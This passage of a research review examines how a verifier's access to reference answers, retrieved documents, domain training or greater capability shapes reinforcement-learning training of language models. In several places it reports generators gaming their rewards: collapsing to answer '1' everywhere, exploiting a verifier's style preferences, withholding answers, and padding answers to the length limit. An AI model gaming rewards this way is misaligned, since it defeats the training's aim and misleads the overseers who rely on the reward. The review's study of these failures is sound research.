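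The trained "reference-free" judge was also exposed to reference answers indirectly. To make its training data, Aggarwal and colleagues sampled attempts from the generator and had GPT-OSS-120B mark them by comparing each with the reference answer. The judge learned from 18,774 of these marks, and some of its problems came from the same collection as the generator's training problems. Its dose was therefore not zero, which could explain why 43.41 and 43.24 are so close. But this can't explain why the off-the-shelf judge's two results are almost as close, because that judge had no such training.

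The accuracy figures also have a weakness, because the judges were tested against the same kind of mark. These marks compare only final answers, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct. In one published training example, about magnetic fields in a moving fluid, the attempt includes the false claim that a fraction is largest when its denominator is largest. It still ends with the right inequality, and GPT-OSS-120B marks it correct. A judge without the key that rejected this attempt would lose accuracy but arguably train the generator better. Some of the references in the judge's data are also only majority votes among a model's own attempts. Part of the 16 points may therefore come from agreement with the key rather than better mathematics.

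Even if the whole 16 points are real, a long run with a very weak penalty can hide the difference between two verifiers with $J$ above zero. The penalty's coefficient in these runs was 0.001, and 1,000 steps of 32 problems would pass through the 3,000 problems more than ten times. A model trained with a judge at 0.44 may have had time to catch up with one trained with a judge at 0.76. If so, the benefit of the references would show up early in training but not in the final scores.

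The same reference answers helped even less when the verifier used them poorly. With the references, a rule-based checker brought the generator to 35.67, barely above its starting score, and a small specialised verifier brought it to 37.67. Both scores were below the 38.84 that Qwen3-1.7B achieved by judging outputs like its own without references.

### Covering some of the questions

A verifier can also have the answers to only part of the training set. The method used to score the remaining questions then matters a great deal.

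When a reference answer is missing, a majority vote often replaces it. The generator makes several attempts, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. Training on these votes tends to work for a while and then collapse. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way ended up answering "1" to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1.

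Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, asked how many real answers it takes to prevent this, and for which questions. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with reference answers for 20% of them and majority votes for the rest. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Reference answers supplied | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
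|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.89 | 14.72 | 25.39 |
| None, votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20%, where they correct the vote most | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| 20%, chosen by a predictor, doubtful questions dropped | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Giving the verifier reference answers for a random fifth of the questions produced no meaningful gain in average accuracy. If accuracy rose linearly with coverage, these answers would have closed a fifth of the gap between having no answers and having all of them, a gain of about 1.8 points for the 4B model and 1.6 for the 8B model. Accuracy actually changed by +0.1 and −1.1 points, respectively.

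The straight line assumes that the verifier merely guesses on uncovered questions and that the generator learns each question separately, and neither is true here. A wrong majority vote rewards the generator's most common mistake every time it appears. The resulting habits also spread to other questions, as the model that answered "1" to everything shows. When Wang and colleagues gave zero weight to questions with wrong votes, performance stabilised. Training on the covered fifth alone, with no reward for the other questions, also beat training on the covered fifth plus votes on the rest. In a coverage experiment, then, a verifier that abstains when it lacks the answer can do better than one that gives a verdict anyway.

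To find the questions where an answer is worth most, Wang and colleagues compare the GRPO advantages that a group of attempts would get from the true answer with those it gets from the vote. Their score for a question is the distance between the two lists of advantages:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

Here $A$ is the list of advantages computed with the true answer and $\tilde{A}$ the list computed with the vote. Suppose that of eight attempts at a problem, five agree on a wrong answer, two are right and one is wrong in some other way. The vote gives each of the five an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29. The true answer gives the two right attempts +1.73 and the other six −0.58. The distance is about 5.3, close to the largest possible value of 5.7. If the vote is right, the distance is zero, because the reference answer changes nothing. If the vote is wrong and no attempt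 is right, the true answer makes every advantage zero and the distance is 2.8. In that case the reference answer stops the wrong answer from being reinforced but provides no training signal toward the right one.

The distance also measures how far training on the vote shifts the update away from the direction that the true answers would give. In the simplest case that Wang and colleagues analyse, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is $1 - s^2/2G$, where $G$ is the number of attempts. The cosine ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. For the group with five matching wrong answers it is about −0.75, so training on the vote would undo much of what training on the truth would teach. Questions score high when the generator sometimes answers them correctly but its most common answer is wrong. This fits the view that a verifier helps mainly by picking among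 answers the generator can already produce.

A preliminary experiment restricted every selection rule to questions on which the vote was wrong, so that none of the budget went to votes that were already right. Random choice still ended in collapse, as did two rules based on the generator's uncertainty. Choosing the questions with the largest distances mostly avoided it.

This result is weaker evidence for targeted knowledge than it seems. Computing the distance requires the true answer to each question, so although only 20% of the answers entered the rewards, all of them were used to choose the questions. The selection rule also did not help the smallest model in the main comparison, which scored 22.76 with it and 22.86 with random choice.

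The practical method replaces the answer key with two small classifiers, trained on the answers already obtained. One estimates whether a vote is right, and the other estimates how much a wrong vote distorts the update. With the 4B and 8B models, the method kept the most trustworthy 25% of votes, obtained answers for 20% of the questions and discarded the other 55%. The 8B model scored within a point of a version trained on every answer. The random-choice runs kept all their votes, so discarding votes may have helped as much as choosing which answers to obtain.

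Wang and colleagues also varied the budget for the 1.7B model, which gives the closest thing to a coverage curve. The practical method improved as the share of answers grew, matching full coverage at 40% and passing it at 80%. More knowledge can't explain why 80% did better than full coverage, because full coverage provides more answers. Either dropping unhelpful questions helps in itself, or the differences are within noise.

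Collapsed runs look better in the table than in the training curves. The stated aim was to maximise the score of the best saved copy of the model, which would leave out whatever happened after the peak. The comparison by Aggarwal and colleagues has the same problem, but here the published curves show the collapse.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which questions an annotator should answer. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) argues for the ones the model is most uncertain about, because random annotation wastes scarce labels. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, choosing the questions with the most scattered answers gave 22.53, 31.54 and 36.88 for the three model sizes. Random choice did slightly better for the two smaller models and worse for the largest. Scattered answers don't reliably reveal mistakes the model makes confidently, and they can easily all be wrong.

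On a set of logic puzzles, the straight line predicted the effect of partial coverage more accurately. The 1.7B model scored 3.6% with votes alone, 6.4% with answers for a random fifth of the puzzles, 14.7% with answers for the fifth where they corrected the vote most, and 20.9% with all the answers. The random fifth added 2.8 points, compared with the line's prediction of about 3.5. The effect of partial coverage thus depends on the task and on how the generator's unsupervised mistakes behave, so one coverage curve can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

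### Wrong answers in the key

The cleanest dose-response evidence comes from corrupting the reference answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a rule-based checker, and replaced a growing share of the reference answers with the model's own wrong answers to the same problems. Average accuracy fell with each increase, from a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. The decline was steepest on AIME, the hardest competition in the set, where accuracy fell 11.4 points when all the reference answers were wrong.

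Before running this series, Zhu and Kang checked that the answers meant to be wrong were in fact wrong. They started from a dataset that earlier researchers had used as 100% incorrect. Eight of 20 sampled answers were right, so the supposed zero dose contained a fair amount of correct knowledge. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one; in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in another form. Zhu and Kang then checked the data more fully, using GPT-5 Pro, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of it, which left 12,769 problems.

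The earlier researchers had reported that training on this "incorrect" data came within 5 points of training on correct data on MATH-500, a standard set of school competition problems. With the cleaned data, the gap was 9.0 points. Zhu and Kang attribute the difference to contamination, which surely explains part of it, but their own curve suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. If accuracy changes roughly in proportion to the share of wrong answers, making a sixth of the answer key correct should raise accuracy by less than two points. Contamination could account for the full four points only if the last few correct answers matter much more than the rest.

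A wrong reference does something that random noise does not. The verifier now rejects every correct answer, so its false-negative rate is 1, and its Youden index is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - 1 = -\rho^+$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of the generator's wrong answers that happen to match the wrong reference. If the generator never gives the listed mistake, $J$ is zero and the question teaches nothing. If it does give it, $J$ is negative and training pushes towards the mistake. Since the mistakes came from the model itself, it reproduced them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong key than on the correct one.

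The theory would therefore predict worse performance on the training questions than before training. On new questions, the model trained on a completely wrong key still did slightly better than the untrained model when each made one attempt. Rewarding a model only for putting an answer in the required box did as well or better, by 1.2 to 5.6 points. This gives a rough idea of how much of the gain from a correct key is unrelated to knowing the answers.

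That slight improvement disappeared when the models had several attempts. The generator trained on correct answers solved more problems than the untrained one at every number of attempts that Zhu and Kang tested, while the one trained on wrong answers fell behind the untrained model by up to 6.1 points. Training on wrong answers had made the generator more consistent and narrower. It also shortened the solutions, which averaged 932 tokens (word fragments) on AIME with a wholly wrong answer key, compared with 1,343 with a correct one.

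Random answers did more damage than the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang replaced the references with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy dropped 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. According to the formula, random answers should have done less harm, because the generator would rarely match them and $J$ would be close to zero. The difference may be because the model's own mistakes come at the end of reasonable-looking solutions, so rewarding them still rewards working through a problem, while rewarding a match with a random number rewards a lucky guess.

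Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with flipped rewards, in which the verifier gave the opposite of the right verdict on 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. But at moderate rates, the two kinds of error lowered accuracy by similar amounts, since Zhu and Kang found a loss of a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with half the references wrong. Flipping half of the verdicts, however, stopped learning altogether. A flipped verdict rewards every wrong answer to a question, whereas a wrong reference rewards only one of them. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different algorithms and base models.

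Zhu and Kang tried five modifications of the GRPO training algorithm with half of the reference answers wrong, and none consistently beat the ordinary version. One modification corrects the rewards for known error rates, and they gave it the true rates. But it assumes that errors are random, and a wrong reference answer misleads the verifier about the same question every time.

Real answer keys contain errors of this persistent kind. Zhu and Kang hand-checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Training on the corrected version raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a test set that had also been corrected. Interpolating between the ends of the mathematics curve suggests a loss of about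 6 points for a key with 62% wrong answers, so the real errors did at least comparable harm, and in much larger models.

These results are compatible with the flat comparison by Aggarwal and colleagues, despite the apparent tension. A capable judge without a reference can still rely on its own mathematics, but a rule-based checker given a wrong reference has no such fallback and gives misleading verdicts. The slope of Zhu and Kang's curve therefore reflects the harm of false information as well as the value of true information, so it would overstate how much a judge gains from being told the answer.

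### Who writes the references

Open-ended requests, such as those for advice or creative writing, have no single correct answer, so a reference can only be a good example. The dose depends on how good that example is. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 60,000 varied instructions, with references written by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model.

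Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate the references directly. In the second, it wrote five answers to each instruction and then acted as its own judge, comparing them two at a time. The best and worst of the five went into direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The judge either saw the reference or did not. Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measured the outcome by having a GPT-4-class model compare each answer with one written by GPT-4:

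| Stage | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| After imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then judged without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then judged with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

In all four comparisons, giving the judge references added 2.3 to 5.6 points over judging without them. The smallest gain, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the reported margins of error. This result is more encouraging than the one in mathematics.

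Most of the improvement, however, came from imitation, where the generator uses the references directly and no verifier is involved. Imitation accounted for 28.9 of the 48.1 points that Llama gained on AlpacaEval. Judging without references added 13.6, and including the references in the judge's prompt added another 5.6. These shares depend on the order of the stages, since the judge could only add improvements that imitation had not already made.

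Even in the reference-free condition, the judge had just trained on all 60,000 references, for the same instructions it was now judging, and had presumably retained some of what they taught. The extra 2.3 to 5.6 points therefore measure the benefit of showing the references to a judge that has already trained on them. The benefit could be larger for a judge that had never seen them.

How the judge used a reference also mattered. Shi and colleagues also scored answers by ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference, and by BERTScore, which compares the two texts by meaning. With the same references, these metrics gave Llama 56.4 and 58.8 on AlpacaEval, well below the 67.5 from a language model judging without a reference. ArmoRM, a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on other feedback, reached 73.9 without using the references.

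References clearly helped both models on coding and mathematics, where a reference is most likely to supply a fact the judge lacks. On creative tasks the benefit was still considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen. We would expect this pattern if some of the effect comes from knowledge. But DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so a judge that favours answers resembling DeepSeek-V3's will also favour whatever style those benchmarks reward.

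To vary reference quality, Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references written by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. The final AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4. Nearly all of that drop occurred before the judge was involved, because imitating the weaker references brought the model to only 28.7, compared with 53.9 in the original experiment. Including the references in the judge's prompt then added 1.8 points, compared with 5.6 for the DeepSeek references.

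On Arena-Hard the order reversed. The weaker references added 16.6 points to the judge's contribution and the stronger ones only 4.9, and the final scores were almost equal, at 58.3 and 58.7. The weaker references are unlikely to have given the judge more information. They added more because the reference-free judge had raised the score by only one point over imitation in that condition, which left more room for improvement. Reference quality changed the generator, the judge and the starting point of the second stage at once, so these figures don't give a dose-response curve for the verifier. Keeping the imitation stage fixed and changing only the references in the judge's prompt would come much closer.

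A verifier can also get information from a reference indirectly, through a rubric that lists criteria for a good answer. Shi and colleagues cite work on rubric-based rewards by Gunjal and colleagues, among others, and some of this work builds the criteria from reference answers. The verifier then applies the criteria without needing the reference, and the dose is the information from the reference that the criteria retain. A rubric written without the reference is a natural control, because the verifier gets the same kind of document in both conditions. Its writer still brings their own knowledge of the subject, though, so it isn't quite a sham reference.

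## Giving the verifier retrieval, domain training or more capability

An experimenter can avoid writing a reference answer to each question in advance by letting the verifier look things up, training it in the subject, or replacing it with a stronger model. Compared with an answer key, all three give the experimenter less precise control over how much the verifier knows.

### Checking answers against documents

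A retrieval-augmented reward scores an answer by comparing it with documents from a search. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used one to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make confidently.

They started with real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts. For each request, they ran a web search using the collection's answer as the query and saved up to ten pages. During training, the generator writes a new answer, and a keyword search picks the eight passages from the saved pages that best match it. Qwen3-32B then checks the request, answer and passages together for contradictions. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise, and GRPO uses this reward to update the generator.

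The main alternative, VeriScore, splits the answer into separate claims, retrieves four shorter passages for each one, and scores the answer by the share of claims that the passages support. An answer with nine supported claims and one false one gets 0.9 from VeriScore and 0 from the binary reward. Suppose a generator gets each claim right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its expected VeriScore is 0.9 however many claims it makes, but its chance of a flawless answer falls from 59% with five claims to 35% with ten and 4% with thirty. The binary reward therefore strongly encourages it to leave out doubtful claims.

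Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with both rewards and with a language-model judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10 without documents. They also tried two methods that don't score new answers during training: imitating the generator's own most factual answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of more and less factual ones. All figures are percentages. The first two columns count errors, so lower is better:

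| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers, "I don't know" allowed | PopQA accuracy, must answer | GPQA accuracy, must answer | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 20.2 | 48.2 | 54.7 |
| Imitation | 60.9 | 60.2 | 20.4 | 47.9 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 18.6 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
| Quality judge, no documents | 65.4 | 58.4 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 19.6 | 47.7 | 42.2 |
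| Binary retrieval reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 20.6 | 48.8 | 53.9 |

The retrieval rewards reduced errors far more than anything else in the table. Yet when the generator had to answer every question, its accuracy on PopQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (hard science questions) hardly changed. It had instead learned when to withhold answers or claims. On PopQA, the binary reward reduced wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%, and the generator declined to answer the remaining 55%. In biographies, the generator made 13.6 claims per answer, down from 30.0. Correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so false claims fell from about 21 to 5.

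In this experiment, the verifier used outside knowledge to teach the generator the limits of its own knowledge. The generator may also have learned a few facts about the topics in its training requests, but PopQA and GPQA cover other topics and would not detect that.

The reward makes silence attractive. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. A generator that always declined would get a perfect score, and the main thing preventing this is the penalty for moving away from the original model. When Chen and colleagues set that penalty low in one test, the generator wrote very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty solved the problem. They also stopped training when a saved copy lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, so the good AlpacaEval score partly reflects when they stopped. (The VeriScore run still ended well beyond that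 limit.)

None of these comparisons isolates retrieval. The quality judge had no documents, but it also answered a different question. In one example, correcting a factual error raised its score by only 0.1. A fairer control would have the same verifier look for the same contradictions without the passages. Chen and colleagues ran the reverse check, keeping the verifier and documents but replacing the yes/no verdict with a rating from 0 to 10. The generator then exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. The scoring rule can therefore change the result even when the verifier has the same information.

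The earlier *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) came closer to switching outside knowledge on and off. Tian and colleagues ranked a model's own answers in two ways, by checking their claims against Wikipedia and by measuring the model's confidence in them. Training the model with DPO on either set of rankings reduced factual errors, so part of the benefit required no outside source.

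Later work has moved towards scoring fresh answers throughout training, because training on a fixed set produces smaller gains. In the table, DPO on a fixed set of answers ranked by VeriScore achieves about a third of the binary reward's improvement on long answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed dataset, because even the preferred answers contain errors and the pairs don't change as the generator does.

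Retrieved documents can also supply a list of what a good answer should include. In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) extract short factual statements from each retrieved page, merge them into a checklist, and reward the generator for the share its answer covers, minus a penalty for excessive length. The generator also reads the retrieved pages, in both training and testing, so the verifier has no private knowledge to pass on. The generator can instead learn to make better use of a source.

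Their results do show how much the verifier's reading of the documents matters. The generator's average fact recall on the LongFact benchmark was 72.8% after training, compared with 49.6% for a model prompted with the retrieved pages. When Wang and colleagues built the checklist from whole pages, without first extracting the individual facts, recall after training was only 37.0%, worse than with prompting, even though the assigned dose was the same set of pages.

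Neither retrieval study trains generators at several levels of retrieval, for instance with one, four and eight passages or with parts of the document collection removed, so neither provides a dose-response curve for documents. The shape of such a curve would depend on the reward. When a relevant page is missing, a verifier that checks for contradictions accepts false claims the page would have contradicted, while one that requires support rejects true claims the page would have supported. Partial loss of coverage therefore produces mainly false positives under the first reward and mainly false negatives under the second. With no documents at all, the contradiction reward gives every answer 1 and a strict support reward gives every answer 0, so GRPO learns nothing under either. An experimenter who found different curves could easily mistake this effect of the reward for a difference in how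 well generators absorb knowledge.

### Training the verifier in the subject

The 32-billion-parameter judge that Aggarwal and colleagues trained had learned to mark mathematics from attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, the generator it would later score. To see whether that mattered, they trained two more judges in the same way on attempts by other models. All the judges worked without reference answers when they scored the generator:

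| How the 32B judge was prepared | Generator's average over five competitions | Average without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 41.88 | 45.7 |
| Trained on attempts by Llama-3.1-8B | 41.08 | 44.6 |
| Trained on attempts by Qwen3-8B | 40.41 | 44.6 |
| Trained on the generator's own attempts | 43.41 | 45.9 |

Each trained judge became more accurate on held-out attempts of the kind it had trained on, but only the one trained on the generator's own attempts produced a better generator than prompting did. If the training had mainly taught mathematics, it should have helped no matter who wrote the attempts. That judge seems to have learned to recognise the generator's typical mistakes, which is useful for scoring but isn't subject knowledge in the usual sense.

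Even that benefit is uncertain, because most of the 1.5-point lead over prompting comes from HMMT 2024, where the two generators' scores differ by the equivalent of two problems. On the other four competitions, the lead is about 0.3 points. The disadvantage of training on other models' attempts is more consistent, at about a point in both cases, although each figure comes from a single run.

The same recipe barely improved Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy when it was trained to grade its own attempts, while Qwen3-32B improved by 10 percentage points. The generator reached 37.79 with the trained small judge and 38.84 with the untrained one. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge has to be considerably more capable than the generator. Because a verifier can gain little from its assigned dose of training, experimenters need to check whether its accuracy improved before treating a flat result from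 domain training as evidence about the generator.

Specialist training by other groups didn't help much either. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model built for mathematics that returns only a number, raised the same generator's score to 36.12. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model of similar size, raised it to 35.96. Both gains were less than a point.

A verifier can also learn to use a tool. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, running Python code when a calculation needed checking. In this test, the verifier only chose the best of 128 candidate solutions from an unchanged generator. Its choices were correct on 79.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 72.4% for a prompted version of the same model, and on 53.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 36.7%, a difference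 of five problems out of 30. The verifier's training, tool and longer checking procedure were introduced together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The Python tool also adds accuracy in arithmetic more than knowledge of mathematics.

### Knowing more and marking better

The most common way to improve a verifier is to use a stronger model, which usually knows more and also marks better. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately models mark answers with and without a reference answer. Half of the 2,000 answers were correct. Without references, Qwen3-32B marked 78.9% of them accurately and Qwen3-1.7B marked 62.1%. With references, Qwen3-1.7B reached 81.1%, so the references improved its accuracy more than switching to the nearly nineteen times larger model did.

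Yan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter generator with five of these verifiers, all using references. Their marking accuracy was 61% for Llama-3.2-3B, 67% for a rule-based checker, 81% for Qwen3-1.7B, 92% for Qwen3-4B and 95% for GPT-OSS-20B. Training with the last two clearly improved the generator's results on three mathematics tests. Weak verifiers could leave it worse than before training.

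It is a little surprising that any of them did harm, because 61% accuracy on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers means a Youden index $J$ of about 0.22, and a verifier with random errors and a positive $J$ should help, though slowly. But a verifier can be much less accurate on some kinds of answers than it is on average. Yan and colleagues also assembled 1,000 answers on which strong models had disagreed. Llama-3.2-3B judged 33.9% of them correctly, while rejecting every answer would have scored 70.9%. Its $J$ on these answers cannot be above 0.07 and may be well below zero. If a generator starts producing answers of this kind, the verifier can make it worse.

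Aggarwal and colleagues' judges without references test capability more directly, because each judge has to rely on its own mathematics. The generator's score started at 35.20 and rose to 35.67 with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, 38.84 with Qwen3-1.7B, 41.88 with Qwen3-32B and 41.29 with GPT-OSS-120B. Size alone predicts these scores poorly, since the 1.7B judge produced a higher score than the 8B judge, and the 120B judge did no better than the 32B one.

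The two Qwen judges come from the same family, so comparing them changes the fewest other things. If the 32B judge helped more because it knew more of the answers, giving both judges the reference answers should remove its advantage. In the published averages, it nearly does: the gap between the resulting generators falls from 3.0 points to 0.5. Excluding HMMT 2024, however, the gap falls only from 3.8 points to 3.1. This would suggest that most of the larger judge's advantage comes from something other than having the right answer, perhaps from being better at rejecting bad reasoning or at interpreting the reference answers. Each of the four setups was run only once, so we can't tell which result to trust.

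### Twelve verifiers with the same rubrics

The largest capability comparison covers professional questions with no single correct answer. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, screened 52 models as verifiers and trained generators with 12 of them. The main experiments used HealthBench, a set of medical tasks. Each task has a rubric whose criteria carry points, some of them negative for bad behaviour. The verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

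$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the verifier considers criterion $j$ met and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the number of points. Every verifier received the same rubric, which already contains much of the medical knowledge needed for marking.

Three models that took no part in training, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the trained generators. The same three also provided the standard for judging the verifiers. The agreement figure below is F1, which combines how often the verifier was right when it marked a criterion as met with how many of the met criteria it found. GDPval is a separate test of general capability on professional work. The generators are three sizes of Qwen3, and their scores are for a mix of hard and ordinary tasks:

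| Verifier | Agreement (F1) | GDPval | 8B generator | 4B generator | 1.7B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 1115 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 549 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.79 | 832 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 flash | 0.79 | 1205 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 822 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
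| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 1013 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 499 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 1045 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Ministral 14B | 0.70 | 657 | 0.41 | – | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 725 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.60 | 862 | 0.38 | – | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 239 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Plesner and colleagues emphasise that the verifier that agrees most with the markers is not always the best one to train with. GPT oss 20B agreed with the markers more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8B generator scored 0.37 when trained with GPT oss 20B and 0.46 when trained with Grok. The test set contained 100 hard tasks and 40 ordinary ones, and each ordinary task counted four times as much. The two generators scored 0.28 and 0.32 on the hard tasks and, working back from the weights, about 0.43 and 0.55 on the ordinary ones. So most of the difference comes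 from 40 tasks, with only one training run per verifier.

Leaving out Qwen3 8B, whose training collapsed, agreement still correlates with the 8B generator's score at about 0.6 on the mixed tasks and 0.8 on the hard ones, compared with about 0.8 and 0.9 for GDPval. There are only eleven verifiers, and LFM2 24B accounts for part of each correlation, so the difference between the two predictors could be due to chance. But it fits the idea that general ability improves a verifier in ways that agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't capture.

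Disagreement among the markers also limits how closely a verifier can match them. The three markers agree with one another on 84% to 91% of criteria, and the best verifiers agree with them about 85% of the time. Differences in agreement among the best verifiers may therefore largely reflect which marker each one resembles.

F1 also weights every criterion equally, while the reward doesn't. If a rubric has one criterion worth ten points and four worth one point each, a verifier that gets only the ten-point criterion wrong agrees with the markers 80% of the time, but its reward is off by 10 of the 14 points. A verifier that gets two of the one-point criteria wrong agrees only 60% of the time, yet it usually still ranks the answers correctly. Under GRPO, the generator learns from this ranking.

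LFM2 24B is close to a zero dose. About 40% of the criteria were met, and at that rate its agreement figures imply a $J$ of roughly zero. The 8B generator trained with it still improved from 0.16 to 0.21 on the hard tasks. The same generator reached 0.34 with the best verifiers, so over a quarter of its gain with them may not have required accurate verdicts. Training with LFM2 24B badly damaged the smaller generators. The 1.7B model's answers shrank from about 800 tokens to roughly one, and its score on the mixed tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.03.

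Every generator trained with Qwen3 8B as the verifier ended far below its starting point, even though the verifier's agreement was respectable. Self-grading can't be the whole reason, since the 4B and 1.7B generators collapsed too. Plesner and colleagues couldn't identify the cause.

Only three of the eleven verifiers with results improved the smallest generator on the mixed tasks, though nine improved it on the hard tasks alone. Even Gemma 4 31B, which raised the generator's hard-task score from 0.08 to 0.26, appears to have lowered the generator's score on the ordinary tasks by about five points.

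In finance, GPT oss 120B had one of the highest agreement figures, but its generator scored 0.38, while those of four other verifiers scored 0.45 or 0.46. By the end of that run, 96% of the answers were cut off at the length limit, up from 9% at the start. The verifier may well have known enough finance but rewarded length, or at least failed to discourage it.

The practical conclusion in the title is reasonable within these limits. Gemma 4 26B graded 1,000 medical tasks for about $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 under the more careful marking procedure, and the generators trained with it finished, on average, within 0.01 of the best in each comparison. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, ran no controlled repeats, and never trained a generator with one of the three markers. Several cheap verifiers did as well as the expensive ones they tried,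 but the study can't show how much an even better verifier would add.

### Why the mathematics experiment looks different

Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment with equations and matrices seems to contradict this. Two verifiers that both looked fairly accurate had opposite effects on the generator, even though they used the same answer key. The small specialised one, general-verifier, agreed with human markers 82.74% of the time and made the generator worse. GPT-OSS-120B agreed 95.24% of the time and more than doubled the generator's score. Aggarwal and colleagues infer that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage.

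The agreement figures only weakly support that inference. They come from 168 answers on which the rule-based checker, math-verify, had disagreed with OpenAI's o3, so math-verify was almost certain to score badly. It agreed with the human markers only 5.95% of the time, and its $J$ on this set is about −0.88. A verifier that misleading throughout training would have ruined the generator, yet the generator trained with math-verify improved slightly. The percentages describe contested cases, and nobody reports how often each verifier was wrong on the answers it scored in training.

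The experiment's results match those of Plesner and colleagues in one respect. Agreement did not correctly rank the verifiers, since the one with the lowest agreement produced the second-best generator. The generator trained with the general verifier dropped from 12.5 to 0.42 on AIME 2024 but rose from 18.1 to 31.1 on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond, which suggests bad habits more than a general loss of ability. Training with the same verifier also modestly improved Qwen3-1.7B.

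GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage because it wrote the training problems, produced the reference answers by majority vote among its own attempts, and decided which of those attempts were equivalent. It probably found its own notation easy to recognise. Its lead nearly disappeared on the second set of problems, DeepScaleR, which comes from human-written competitions. But those answers were also easier to match, so the smaller lead could be due to their source or their form.

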